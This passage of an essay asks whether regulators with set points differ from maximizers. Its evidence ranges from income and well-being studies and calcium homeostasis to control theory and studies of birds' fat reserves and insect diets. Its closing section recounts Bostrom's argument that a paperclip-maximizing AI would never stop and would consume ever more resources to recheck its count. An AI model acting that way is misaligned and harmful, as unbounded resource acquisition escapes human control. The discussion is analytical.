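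Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported the best-known threshold in 2010. They found that Americans' day-to-day emotional well-being stopped improving above an income of about $75,000 a year, though their ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising. In *Happiness, Income Satiation and Turning Points Around the World* (2018), Andrew Jebb, Louis Tay, Ed Diener and Shigehiro Oishi looked for thresholds worldwide, using Gallup surveys of more than 1.7 million people. Respondents rated their lives from 0 to 10 and said which emotions they had felt the day before. Life ratings levelled off at about $95,000 and emotional well-being at $60,000 to $75,000, adjusted for household size. The thresholds were higher in richer regions. In some regions life ratings fell at still higher incomes, which is the pattern Bateson suspected.

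*Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even Above $75,000 per Year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found that well-being rose in proportion to the logarithm of household income, with no plateau or decline. The slope was as steep above $80,000 as below it. The study used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt, and they answered on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. A logarithmic curve rises ever more slowly but never levels off. Every doubling of income brings the same gain, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much well-being as going from $50,000 to $100,000.

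Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the app data together, with Barbara Mellers as a facilitator, in *Income and Emotional Well-Being: A Conflict Resolved* (2023). They found a plateau only among the least happy people, roughly the bottom fifth, whose well-being improved with income up to about $100,000 and little after that. Among happier people, well-being kept rising, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000. They concluded that the 2010 study had in effect measured unhappiness. Its questions about the previous day were yes-or-no, and most people gave the happy answer, which left no room for richer people to score higher. Jebb and his colleagues also used yes-or-no questions about emotions, so the same problem may explain their emotional thresholds. It less easily explains the plateau in life ratings, which used an eleven-point scale.

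The gains at the top are small in any case. The median person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a scale of 100, than the median person with $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income.

In a 2024 working paper, *Money and Happiness: Extended Evidence Against Satiation*, Killingsworth added surveys of millionaires and of some of the richest Americans. These wealthy respondents had an average life satisfaction between 5.5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000. But one of the surveys had only 49 respondents and dated from the 1980s, so the comparison is rough.

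Windfalls are better evidence about what money does to people, because the recipients did not have to earn it. Neither of the following two studies suggests that money is toxic. *Wealth Redistribution Promotes Happiness* (Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn, 2022) reports on 200 people in several countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. The money made them happier, and the benefit was detectable at household incomes up to $123,000. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effect on happiness was smaller.

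Studies of income don't prove that money has no bliss point, since it may be higher than the incomes anyone has studied. The psychologist Clyde Coombs modelled preference as closeness to an ideal point, and the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* illustrates his model with political candidates. A voter whose ideal is to the left of every candidate will rank them from left to right, as if further left were always better. A researcher could discover that voter's ideal point only if a candidate further to the left stood.

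We might also expect money to behave differently from calcium because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, economists often let it stand for all other goods. A person with enough bread, shoes and holidays still has a use for money if there is anything left to buy. Money also comes about as close to free disposal as any good, because its owner can give it away. If people in some regions are worse off above a certain income, either earning the money harms them or something keeps them from giving it up. Jebb and his colleagues suggested the long hours and heavy responsibilities of well-paid work as the cause, which would be a drawback of the job omitted from the objective. Van Fleet imagines a similar drawback for a monopolist, whose higher profits attract government interference. Profit can then have an optimum even if the owner would always like more of it.

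None of this affects how money is counted in an account book, and a fund manager who personally wants no more money still has a duty to increase the fund. Competitions can also reward more without limit, as on a list of the richest people, where more wealth always means a higher or safer place. In a knockout football match, though, a fifth goal is worth nothing to a team that was certain to win with four. Such rules are separate from how people respond to money, and the studies of income suggest that well-being rises slowly over most of the measured range.

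### Satiation without a cost

A critic of Bateson could say that satiation is one more omitted drawback, harder to see because it is inside the organism. This is usually right for curves that turn down. Coombs and Avrunin (1977), in *Single-peaked functions and the theory of preference*, derived such curves from good and bad attributes. They assumed that people first eliminate some of the options and, roughly, that good things satiate and bad things escalate. For example, each extra day of a holiday brings less pleasure than the last, while homesickness and expense grow faster. The good minus the bad then rises to a peak and falls.

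They found that a single peak is inevitable with one component, quite likely with two, and has to be contrived with three or more. If options differ only in pleasure and pain, and people discard any option that is worse than another in both, the remaining options fall into order, because one that offers more pleasure must also bring more pain. With a third component, this order is no longer guaranteed. Bateson wanted an optimum for "all objects and experiences", and experiences usually have more than two good and bad components.

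Excess calcium can harm the body, and the amount of harm depends partly on how well the body disposes of the surplus. A healthy body stores some of it in bone and excretes some through the kidneys. While these routes can cope, extra intake does little harm, although more calcium in the urine makes kidney stones more likely. When disposal fails, the same intake does more damage. The Institute of Medicine reviewed recent cases of people poisoned by calcium supplements, in which intakes of about 3,000 milligrams a day were enough. All but one of the patients had impaired kidneys, and the exception was taking a type of diuretic that reduces calcium excretion. An objective function that counted health, rather than only bone, would include these harms and would therefore turn down at high intakes, for the same reason as the giant horse's.

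Benefits can also plateau. Someone with four nuts has no use for a fifth bolt, even if it does no harm. Extra calcium likewise stops improving bone once the body can lay down no more of it, regardless of how the kidneys handle the excess. A critic can reply that the simple account left out a constraint, such as the number of nuts or the body's capacity. That is true, but including the constraint does not make more bolts better, so this kind of "enough" does not depend on hidden drawbacks.

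Satiation produces a weaker kind of optimum than Bateson wanted, because excess does no harm on a plateau. Uncertainty can also easily remove the plateau. Suppose a household needs one pig for a ceremony, and each pig has an independent 10 per cent chance of dying first. With one pig the household has a 90 per cent chance of holding the ceremony, with two it has 99 per cent, and with three 99.9 per cent. Another pig always improves the odds at least a little, so if pigs were free to buy and keep, a household that cared only about having one for the ceremony would go on acquiring them without limit. It stops at two or three because of the cost of feeding them.

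## How regulation produces an optimum

Calcium intake can vary widely with little effect on health, partly because the body adjusts how much it absorbs and excretes. Blood calcium has a much narrower safe range, and people usually become ill if it falls or rises by about a third. The regulation of blood calcium therefore helps to create the plateau, the range of intakes over which health changes little.

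A regulator can correct departures from a set level without comparing levels to see which is better. Regulation is therefore a more promising example for a defender of Bateson's distinction than the giant horse is.

### The blood calcium loop

The body senses blood calcium with the parathyroid glands, usually four, which lie behind the thyroid in the neck. Their cells carry receptors that bind calcium. When blood calcium falls, the receptors bind less of it, and within minutes the cells release more parathyroid hormone.

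The hormone stimulates the cells that dissolve bone, which holds about 99 per cent of the body's calcium. It also makes the kidneys return more calcium to the blood and excrete more phosphate. Dissolving bone releases phosphate too, and if the kidneys didn't remove it, it would bind some of the new calcium. The hormone also makes the kidneys convert more vitamin D into its active form, which causes the gut to absorb more calcium from food, though this takes a day or more. As blood calcium rises, the receptors bind more of it and the glands release less hormone. In healthy adults, total blood calcium stays between about 2.2 and 2.6 millimoles per litre.

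The loop can hold blood calcium at its normal level without any part of it storing that level. Suppose that the glands release 10 units of hormone for each unit that blood calcium is below 10.5, that each unit of hormone brings 2 units of calcium an hour into the blood, and that the blood loses 10 units an hour. Calcium then settles at 10, where 5 units of hormone exactly replace the loss. If the loss doubles, calcium settles at 9.5. The model includes neither a target of 10 nor any measure by which 9.5 is worse.

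The loop's failures also suggest that it compares nothing. If a surgeon damages the glands while operating on the thyroid, blood calcium falls, nerves fire too easily, and the patient may have muscle spasms or seizures. A benign tumour in one gland can raise blood calcium by releasing hormone at calcium levels that would suppress its release from a healthy gland. In familial hypocalciuric hypercalcaemia, an inherited condition, the receptors are less sensitive to calcium, so the glands keep blood calcium about as steady as in other people but at a higher level. Most people with the condition have no symptoms.

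When someone lacks vitamin D, the gut absorbs too little calcium, and the parathyroid glands respond by releasing more hormone. This can keep blood calcium near normal for years by taking calcium from the bones, which gradually weaken. An objective function for the person's health would have to weigh weak bones against low blood calcium. The loop may well strike the right balance, since very low blood calcium can kill quickly, but the glands have no sensor for bone strength.

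### Ashby's essential variables

Ashby (1952), the cybernetician on whom Bateson relied, gave a general account of such mechanisms in *Design for a Brain*. He used the term *essential variables* for those closely tied to an animal's survival. A man's systolic blood pressure is one, because he will soon die if it falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect. An animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within their limits, and Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps them there.

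One of his examples was blood glucose, which should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. He listed five activities that oppose departures from this range, including the release of stored glucose by the liver and the excretion of glucose by the kidneys. Appetite is another, so the loop can extend outside the body. He saw no difference in principle between the action of a gland and that of a cat that moves towards a dying fire and away from a fierce one.

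Ashby's definition specifies limits but no best amount, so it is closer to the "tolerable limits" of Bateson's 1949 essay than to the single best amount of his later book.

In that essay, Bateson cited Ashby's letter "The Effect of Controls on Stability", which *Nature* had published in February 1945. He concluded from it that complex systems last only if something prevents "the maximization of any variable", and that they must leave some variables free to change. To illustrate the second point, he noted that an engine is unlikely to keep a steady speed if someone clamps the moving weights of its governor.

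The second lesson is sound. Ashby's book, whose chapter on stability lists the letter among its references, contains a system of three variables that shows why. If x, y and z are departures from rest, and a prime marks a rate of change, then

x′ = 6x + 5y − 10z
y′ = −4x − 3y − z
z′ = 4x + 2y − 6z

When x, y and z are all free to vary, they return to zero after any disturbance. If z is held at zero while x is 5 and y is −4, x changes at a rate of 10 and y at a rate of −8, so both move away from zero at increasing speed. When z is free, a rise in x raises z, which pushes x back down, so fixing z to make the system steadier removes the feedback that stabilized it.

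Bateson's first lesson is harder to defend. If "maximization" means growth without limit, the lesson is true almost by definition, because a system in which something grows forever is not in a steady state. But this doesn't show that every variable has an optimum below its highest value. A healthy person's arterial blood steadily carries nearly as much oxygen as it can hold. Ashby remarked that the optimum amount of irritating smoke in a room is zero, so even an essential variable can be best at one end of its range.

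Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, that could reach stability without having a stable set of connections specified in advance. It had four units, each with a magnet whose movements affected the others. When a magnet swung too far, a switch changed that unit's connections, and the changes continued until every magnet stayed within its limits. Much like Simon's satisficer, the homeostat then kept the connections it had reached, even if others would have brought the magnets back to the centre faster.

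### Which regulators minimize a cost

The case for calling regulation maximization comes from control theory. Engineers often design a regulator by assigning penalties to error and effort, then finding the correction that minimizes the total. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) worked backwards from a policy to the criteria that would make it optimal, and found methods for some simple cases. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) credits Kalman with the first detailed analysis of the problem for linear systems with quadratic penalties, published in 1964.

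In the simplest case, x is a variable's departure from its set point. Left alone, it changes at the rate ax. The regulator adds a correction u, so that

x′ = ax + u

and the correction is proportional to the departure, u = −kx. The departure dies away if the strength of the correction, k, is greater than a. Kalman's question is whether this correction minimizes the total, over all future time, of qx² + u². The number q says how heavily error counts compared with effort.

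Suppose that the departure starts at 1. At time t it has shrunk to e^(−(k − a)t), so its square adds up over time to 1/(2(k − a)). The square of the effort adds up to k² times as much. The total cost is therefore

(q + k²) / (2(k − a))

Calculus shows that this is lowest where k² − 2ak − q = 0. For a given k to be the best choice, then, the cost must have

q = k² − 2ak

Let a = 1, which means that the variable runs away from its set point unless something corrects it.

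| Strength of correction, k | Total squared error | Total squared effort | q that would make this k best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

A regulator with k = 3 minimizes a sensible objective, in which squared error counts three times as much as squared effort. A regulator with k = 1.5 also brings the departure to zero, but for it to minimize an objective of the same form, the weight on squared error, q, would have to be −0.75, which would reward error.

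The table shows that the weaker regulator expends as much effort as the regulator with k = 3 and has four times the error, because its corrections are so gentle that the departure lasts a long time. Nobody who disliked both error and effort would choose it, however they weighted the two. Even the negative q fits this regulator only if the departure has to return to zero. Without that condition, an optimizer rewarded for error would make no correction and let x grow.

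The formula can also mislead in the other direction. It gives q = 3 for k = −1 as well, even though a regulator with k = −1 pushes the variable away from its set point. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) warns of a similar problem. The procedure can find a sensible cost for a regulator that doesn't stabilize the system, but a different regulator minimizes that cost. In this example, the regulator with k = 3 minimizes it.

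The problem with k = 1.5 arises only for a variable that runs away when left alone. If a is zero or negative, every positive k gives a positive q. This is probably true of blood calcium, which falls to a low level and stays there in people who have lost their parathyroid glands. So, as far as this crude model applies, a critic of Bateson can find a sensible cost for the calcium loop however strongly it responds.

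Even k = 1.5 is optimal under a different cost function, one that penalizes error and sudden change instead of error and effort. With that strength, x′ = −0.5x, which minimizes the total of 0.25x² + (x′)². (This follows from treating x′ itself as the correction, so that a is 0, the strength is 0.5, and q is 0.25.) Such a cost function might suit a body that sudden changes would harm.

In terms of the original correction, (x′)² is (x + u)², which contains the product of x and u, which engineers call a *cross term*. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* proves that, for linear systems that change in steps, any linear feedback that stabilizes the system minimizes some positive quadratic cost. Sometimes this cost must include cross terms. *Designing MPC controllers by reverse-engineering existing LTI controllers* (2011) gives a method for making them as small as possible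 when copying an existing controller, and notes that the method may not reduce them to zero.

For a critic of Bateson, it matters whether an analysis tests whether a regulator minimizes some objective or assumes that it does. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) gives the exact condition under which a regulator that operates for a fixed period minimizes some quadratic objective, and a best approximation for regulators that do not meet it. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) assumes that the regulator is optimal and works out the weights on error and effort. That assumption is reasonable for a machine designed to be optimal, but a critic who made it about a gland would be assuming what they need to prove.

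These results support the critic's case less than they seem to. In the simple case, q is calculated from k and a alone, so calling a regulator with k = 3 "a minimizer with q = 3" only restates its strength in other units. If the critic may also use cross terms, every linear regulator that works minimizes some cost, so saying that a regulator minimizes a cost adds nothing to saying that it works. To pass the earlier tests, the critic would have to measure the cost separately or use it to predict how k changes with a.

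Natural selection is a better candidate for the maximizer, since it may have set the strength of the response. According to Frank's *A robust control theory analysis of tradeoffs*, a regulator that reacts quickly to real changes in its environment tends to be more sensitive to disturbances. The best strength balances tradeoffs like this one, so it is an optimum of the same kind as the giant horse's size. But the gland only applies that strength, and would keep applying it in surroundings where a different one would be better.

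### Reward as a smaller departure

In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin connected regulation with maximization through learning. In their model, an animal's *drive* measures how far its internal state is from its set point, and an action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If drive is the distance from the set point, an animal that is 10 units short of water gets a reward of 10 for drinking 10 units. Drinking 10 more brings a reward of −10, so the definition of reward already includes the toxicity of excess that Bateson described.

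Keramati and Gutkin proved that if the animal discounts later rewards, maximizing its total reward is the same as minimizing its total discounted departure. Call the successive departures D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, and suppose that each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, its departure at the start. All it can do to raise the total is to reduce the later departures.

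Suppose the first departure is 10 and γ is 0.9. An animal that corrects it at once gets a reward of 10. An animal that lets it grow to 20 and then corrects it gets −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8, so waiting is worse. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second part of the formula disappears, so only the first and last departures count. Both animals then get 10, and neither has any reason to avoid severe thirst as long as it drinks its fill afterwards.

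Keramati and Gutkin suggested that this may help explain why animals discount, since discounting makes them take the shortest route to the set point. But the explanation depends on defining reward as a change in departure. An animal that counted every departure as a loss would avoid the detour without discounting, because 20 is worse than 0.

The proof also doesn't show that glands maximize. It shows only that two objectives agree for an animal that takes future deviations into account. Such an animal might drink before a hot journey, while a simple regulator would wait until its water level fell.

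Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, gave artificial agents a similar task. In standard reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience which actions bring the highest expected total reward. This doesn't work well if the total is supposed to hit a target. Suppose an agent should collect 10 units of something. One plan always yields 10, and another is equally likely to yield 0 or 20. Both yield 10 on average, but the second always misses by 10. To tell the plans apart, a method has to account for how likely each possible total is, as well as the average.

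The agent's choices must also depend on how much it already has, since an agent with 8 units should look for 2 more and an agent with 10 should stop. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore added a running total, which they call the *stock*, to the information the agent uses to choose. They list homeostatic regulation, which means keeping several totals near their targets, among the many problems their method can solve. They also trained an agent to play the video game Pong. By changing its starting stock, they could make the same agent aim for different scores, whereas a standard agent would try to win by as much as possible.

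The Pong agent partly supports the objection to Bateson, because it shows that a maximizer can be built to behave like a regulator by making the target one more objective. But it is not evidence that a regulator such as the parathyroid gland is a maximizer.

The stock also shows how much a complete objective may have to include. An agent that could see the state of the game but not its own running total would lack the information it needed to aim for a score. Ávila Pires and colleagues found that they could turn some of these problems into ordinary reward maximization by making the reward depend on the stock, but that the ordinary method could not handle every objective theirs could.

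### A game whose only prize is to go on playing

A critic may say that the set points themselves serve a larger objective, most obviously survival. In 1974, the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin and the game theorist Anatol Rapoport described evolution as a game that nobody can win. The players can never cash in their chips and leave, so chips are useful only for staying in the game.

This resembles a completed objective, because strategies can be ranked by a player's chance of still being in the game, but the ranking depends on the period considered. Suppose one strategy carries a 1 per cent risk of ruin every year, while another carries a 10 per cent risk in the first year and 0.1 per cent in every later year. After ten years, the first gives about a 90 per cent chance of survival and the second about 89 per cent. After twenty years, the figures are about 82 and 88 per cent. If the game never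 ends, both chances eventually fall to zero, and the strategies tie. "Survive" therefore becomes an objective function only when someone specifies a period or chooses another measure, such as the average time until ruin.

Even so, survival is a clearer objective than the "stability" that Bateson thought the Balinese might be maximizing, because one can count survivors. Stability is also easy to achieve without survival. Ashby noted that when a rat's pulse stops, its temperature soon falls to that of the room and stays there, so he counted stability as success only within the limits of life. Bateson's umpire similarly has to save the players from economic death as well as maintain a steady state.

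Both accounts are less clear about whose survival counts. A Balinese village that expelled a man for refusing to pay his fine may have protected itself at his expense. A salmon that spawns and dies does not survive, but its lineage does, and Ashby explicitly left reproduction out of his account. A critic who offers survival as the completed objective must specify whose survival it is before anyone can judge whether the objective was met.

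Chance can create an optimum within an animal's limits even if the animal scores 1 everywhere inside them and 0 outside. It can remove the plateau in the score, as it did for the household buying pigs, and put a peak in its place. Suppose that a variable is fatal at 0 and at 10, and that every hour it moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. Starting from x, it takes x(10 − x) hours on average to reach one of the limits, which is 9 hours from 1, 21 hours from 3 and a maximum of 25 hours from 5.

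This formula is 10x − x², the same curve as in the earlier example of benefit and cost. Here it comes from two fatal limits and random steps, with no cost inside the limits. A pass mark can therefore produce a single best level, and a critic can say that this level maximizes the expected time to death. But the peak depends on the period, as before. If the animal needs to survive only three hours, every starting level from 4 to 6 is safe, so no single level is best.

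With one limit instead of two, the chance of survival has no peak. A gambler who is ruined only at zero always has a better chance of lasting the night with more chips. Chips in Slobodkin and Rapoport's game are therefore like money as most people think of it. Blood calcium is different because too much of it can also end the game.

Ashby did not always treat adaptation as pass or fail either. He defined it as keeping essential variables within limits, but he praised houses and cars for keeping people's essential variables within narrower limits than they would otherwise have, and he wrote of keeping the light in a room "nearer the optimum". Narrower limits are an improvement only if departures well within the fatal limits do some harm, or if staying near the middle leaves more room to absorb the next disturbance.

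It is hard to tell from a regulator's behaviour which of these is true. Suppose that an uncorrected departure of d does d² units of harm in a day, and that correcting it does 4 units, whatever its size. Total harm is lowest if the regulator ignores departures smaller than 2 and corrects the rest. An observer who saw it tolerate a range of levels might conclude that all of them were equally good, although every departure in that range does some harm.

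## How to tell a regulator from a maximizer

A regulator and a maximizer can look alike under stable conditions, as the quadratic example showed, so an observer has to change the conditions to tell them apart. They can make the variable harder to obtain, let the system have a surplus without giving anything up, or leave it with spare capacity after it has reached its goal.

Imagine two houses that both stay at 20 degrees all winter. In one, a thermostat switches the boiler on below 20 and off above it. In the other, the owner sets the heating by hand and would like 24 degrees, but accepts less because fuel is expensive. Suppose her discomfort is the square of the distance from 24, and each degree of heating costs her 8 in the same units. At 20 degrees, extra warmth would reduce her discomfort at a rate of 2 × 4 = 8 per degree, which equals the fuel cost, so she stays there.

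If the price of fuel rises to 12, the thermostat still keeps its house at 20, while the owner lets hers cool to 18. If fuel becomes free, the thermostat stays at 20 and the owner goes up to 24, stopping there because 25 would be too hot. Her refusal of more free heat shows only that she isn't maximizing heat, so refusing a free surplus is not a sure sign of a regulator.

Now suppose that both houses are at the right temperature and there is fuel and time to spare. The thermostat switches the boiler off and does nothing more until the temperature drops. The owner may still seal the windows or buy a second heater, since either makes a cold house less likely next week. A maximizer keeps acting as long as some available action is worth the effort.

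These tests can mislead, since a maximizer with a steep enough penalty also keeps the same setting when the price changes. An engineer could also connect the thermostat to the fuel meter, set it to 24 degrees for free fuel, and have it lower the setting by half a degree for every unit of price. Its settings at the three prices would then be 20, 18 and 24 degrees, the same as the owner's, although the engineer weighed comfort against cost when choosing the rule and the thermostat only follows it. The difference would show only after a change the engineer had not planned for, such as a child falling sick and needing a warmer room.

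### Tits and sparrowhawks

Small birds put on fat in winter in case they can't find food, but they often carry less than one would expect, possibly because heavier birds are worse at dodging hawks. If so, the risk of carrying fat depends partly on the number of hawks, which has changed a great deal in Britain. Pesticide use severely reduced the sparrowhawk population there in the 1960s, and it recovered after the government restricted the pesticides.

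*Predation risk and the cost of being fat* (Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, 1995) compared the body mass of British great tits since 1950 with changes in the presence of their main predator, the sparrowhawk. *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits* (Furness and Robinson, 2018) reports that great tits became lighter in particular regions when sparrowhawks returned there. A nationwide trend, such as warmer winters, would not be expected to match this regional timing. Gosler and his colleagues also found that individual tits had adjusted their own mass, so the average did not fall only because hawks ate the heaviest birds.

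A regulator with one permanent set point would not do this. If a bird defends a lower level of fat when hawks are around, something other than fat must determine which level it defends. Survival is the obvious candidate, since fat protects against starvation but each extra gram is more dangerous when there are more hawks. Gosler, in *Strategy and constraint in the winter fattening response to temperature*, later wrote that the amount of fat is "not maximized for a given set of circumstances, but optimized". He uses Bateson's terms, but the explanation is the one Bateson's critics give, that the optimum amount of fat balances the risks of starvation and predation to maximize the chance of survival.

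The later data make the hawks look less important. Furness and Robinson analysed more than 900,000 captures of great tits, blue tits and coal tits between 1965 and 2017. In midwinter, adult great tits lost about 0.019 grams a year, or roughly one gram in total for a 19-gram bird. Part of the apparent loss arose because ringers had begun to catch birds earlier in the day. Correcting for this reduced the decline in young blue tits in January by a quarter.

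Body mass was more than twenty times as strongly related to temperature as to the number of hawks, relative to how much each normally varies. The effect of hawks was stronger in mild months, when being lean is less risky for a bird, but the model implies that it reversed in unusually cold ones. Furness and Robinson used a single index of hawk numbers for the whole of England, which would obscure any regional pattern. Their result therefore doesn't refute the earlier study, but it leaves the size of the hawks' effect in doubt. In responding to temperature, the birds are still responding to a change in the value of fat, which is lower in a warm winter.

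It is also uncertain why fat should be dangerous. According to *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk*, studies of flight had failed to show that short-term changes in mass of less than 10 per cent affect a bird's escape, and the great tits' mass fell by only about 5 per cent in total. But fat may be dangerous in another way. *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* describes how wintering shorebirds have to spend extra time feeding to build up their reserves, during which predators can attack them.

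Another test is what an animal does when food is abundant. Beech trees drop huge numbers of seeds in some years, and Bird On!, a website about birds, reports that dominant great tits in Wytham Woods stayed lean in those years. This rules out maximizing food or fat. The birds could still be keeping to a fixed set point or maximizing survival, since fat can be dangerous even when food is plentiful. Comparing ranks is more informative, because it suggests that the best level of fat depends on how reliably a bird can get food. Low-ranking birds, which other birds can push off the food, survived scarce winters better if they were fatter, while dominant birds survived better still and remained lean.

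House sparrows are harder to interpret. Their numbers have fallen on farmland, where many researchers blamed winter starvation, and also in towns. *Mass-dependent predation risk as a mechanism for house sparrow declines?* (2006) found that changes in the birds' mass did not fit the idea that they minimize starvation. It proposed that they also respond to predation risk, which would leave them vulnerable if food became less predictable. Perhaps their set point was the best compromise available, or perhaps it failed to adjust to a new shortage of food. We can't tell which from the falling numbers, because many birds may die even at the best possible set point.

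### What flies and beetles eat

Diet experiments can separate the objective from the choice, because the experimenter can measure one in some animals and the other in different animals. In *Lifespan and reproduction in Drosophila* (2008), Lee, Simpson and colleagues kept 1,008 female fruit flies singly, each on one of 28 liquid diets. The diets differed in concentration and in the ratio of yeast, the protein source, to sugar. Lee and colleagues recorded how much each fly drank, how many eggs it laid and when it died.

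Flies lived longest on a protein-to-carbohydrate ratio of 1:16, laid eggs fastest at 1:2, and laid the most eggs over a lifetime at 1:4. This ratio therefore had three optima, one for each objective function.

Another 225 flies could mix their own diet from two tubes, one of yeast solution and one of sugar, offered in nine pairings of different strengths. In four of the pairings, the flies settled on a ratio of 1:4, even though this meant drinking very different volumes. For example, when the sugar was strong, they kept to the ratio across a fourfold range of yeast strengths.

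This is good evidence for Bateson's critics. Lee and colleagues measured three candidate objectives independently of the flies' choices, and the flies chose the diet that was optimal for the objective closest to fitness. But the experiment also supports what Bateson said about excess, since protein beyond the 1:4 ratio reduced both lifetime egg production and lifespan.

In the other five pairings, all with weaker sugar, the flies took in too much protein. They made up for the weak sugar partly by drinking more yeast, which also contains some carbohydrate. Lee and colleagues suggested that a limit on how much liquid a fly can take in probably contributed. That is plausible for the weakest solutions, but it can't explain every miss. The flies reached the target with sugar at 90 grams a litre and yeast at 45, but missed it when both were at 90, although reaching it would have taken no more of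 the sugar solution and half as much of the yeast solution.

Here a regulated value failed to follow a change in conditions. A fly that compared how its choices affected its lifetime egg production would have drunk less yeast when the yeast was stronger. These flies apparently followed a simpler rule that works when sugar is plentiful but fails when yeast becomes the easier source of carbohydrate. The mistake mattered because flies farther from the target died sooner.

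The match between choice and optimum may also be less general than the 2008 result suggests. Jensen, McClure and colleagues (2015), in *Sex-specific effects of protein and carbohydrate intake on reproduction but not lifespan*, studied both sexes of the same species. Males produced offspring fastest on the intake that gave them the longest lives, while females needed a different intake to lay eggs fastest. Neither sex reached its own optimum for lifetime reproduction. The researchers suggested a conflict between the sexes, which share most of their genes, so a change that moved one sex towards its best diet could move the other away.

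Predatory ground beetles did better, though their experiment used protein and fat instead of protein and carbohydrate. *Optimal foraging for specific nutrients in predatory beetles* (2012) reports that egg production peaked at a particular intake of both nutrients, and that other beetles with a choice of two foods mixed them to reach it. Beetles that had only unbalanced food could not reach that intake. They compromised between eating too much of one nutrient and too little of the other, and so produced the most eggs possible on that food.

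Finding the right compromise is more impressive than reaching the target, because the compromise depends on how much harm each kind of error does as well as on the best intake. But a regulator could still find it if its responses to the two kinds of error were in the right proportion.

A critic has to be careful with apparent failures too. The endangered tiger beetle *Cicindela anchoralis* prefers crickets, a high-protein food, and doesn't correct the imbalance. On this diet it lays more eggs but dies sooner. *Diet-Driven Variations in Longevity and Fecundity of the Endangered Tiger Beetle* suggests that the beetle has evolved to prioritize early reproduction, which would be an advantage if most wild beetles die young anyway. This may be true, but measuring how long wild beetles survive would make it more convincing. Without that evidence, "early reproduction" could just be a name for whatever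 objective makes crickets the right choice.

### The mechanism and its tuning

A great tit need not weigh the risk of starvation against the risk of hawks, just as the thermostat with the fuel meter does not weigh comfort against cost. In *Fatness and fitness*, Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016) calculated the best policy for an imaginary animal whose only objective is to stay alive. At each step, it either rests in safety or forages, and if it forages it may find no food and a predator may attack. A predator is three times as likely to kill it when its fat stores are full as when they are empty.

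With the numbers used in the model, the best policy was to forage whenever reserves were at 19 units or below and to rest otherwise. An animal that follows this policy is a regulator with a set point. It only has to compare its reserves with a number, and it doesn't need to estimate its chance of survival. Yet no other policy would give it a lower death rate.

Regulation and maximization can therefore both describe the same animal, at different levels. The individual corrects departures from a set point, which evolved because animals with worse set points left fewer descendants. Jones (2012) reports a similar view from John Hunt, who worked on the ground beetle study. Hunt doubted that the beetles consciously decide what to eat, and thought hormones or other physiological mechanisms could control their choices.

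A set point that changed only through selection, over generations, would adjust slowly to a new danger. In the model, the best threshold falls as predators become more common, but an animal born with a fixed threshold of 19 would keep it for life. Gosler's tits changed within their lifetimes, which suggests that they have a response that lowers the set point when there are signs of hawks, something like the connection to the fuel meter. Selection could have tuned that response too. If so, it would work for dangers that the birds' ancestors often met but might fail for new ones, as the flies' rule apparently failed with strong yeast and weak sugar.

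Even if selection produced the set point, we should also not assume that it is exactly at the optimum. In Higginson's model, a threshold somewhat below the best one does much more harm than one equally far above it, because a run of bad luck soon starves an animal with too little fat. Selection against carrying too much fat is therefore usually weak, and Higginson and colleagues suggest that the immediate rewards of eating could easily override it.

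When moving between shelter and feeding ground is dangerous, the model's best policy has two thresholds. The animal starts foraging at the lower one, stops at the upper one, and between them continues whatever it was doing. The gap exists because switching is risky, so the levels inside it need not be equally safe, even though it resembles Bateson's "tolerable limits".

The biologist John Speakman had already proposed two limits on human body fat, but he thought they evolved separately. Fire and social life protected humans from predators, he argued, so the upper limit could drift while the lower one stayed in place. In Higginson's model, both thresholds rise when predators become less dangerous. A later review, *Obesity*, replies that this link comes from the model's assumptions. It also describes Speakman's argument that, as fatness increases, the falling risk of starvation and the rising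 risk of predation roughly cancel over a wide range. If he is right, the range is close to a true plateau, and selection has only weakly favored any one level within it. Comparing related populations that have lived with and without predators could help decide between the two accounts, since the lower limit should differ between those populations on Higginson's account but not on Speakman's.

### Agents with a written objective

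Nobody has to infer an artificial agent's objective, because a programmer has written it down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a finite goal might not make such an agent stop. A machine that maximizes the probability that it has made a million paperclips can always remove a little more doubt by counting them again. It therefore never stops, and it may use ever more resources to go on checking, like the household that would keep acquiring pigs for its ceremony if they were free. A device that runs until its counter reads one million would stop, even if the counter were wrong. A small penalty for effort would stop the maximizer too, just as the cost of feed stops the household, although for a powerful machine it may be hard to list everything that should be penalized.

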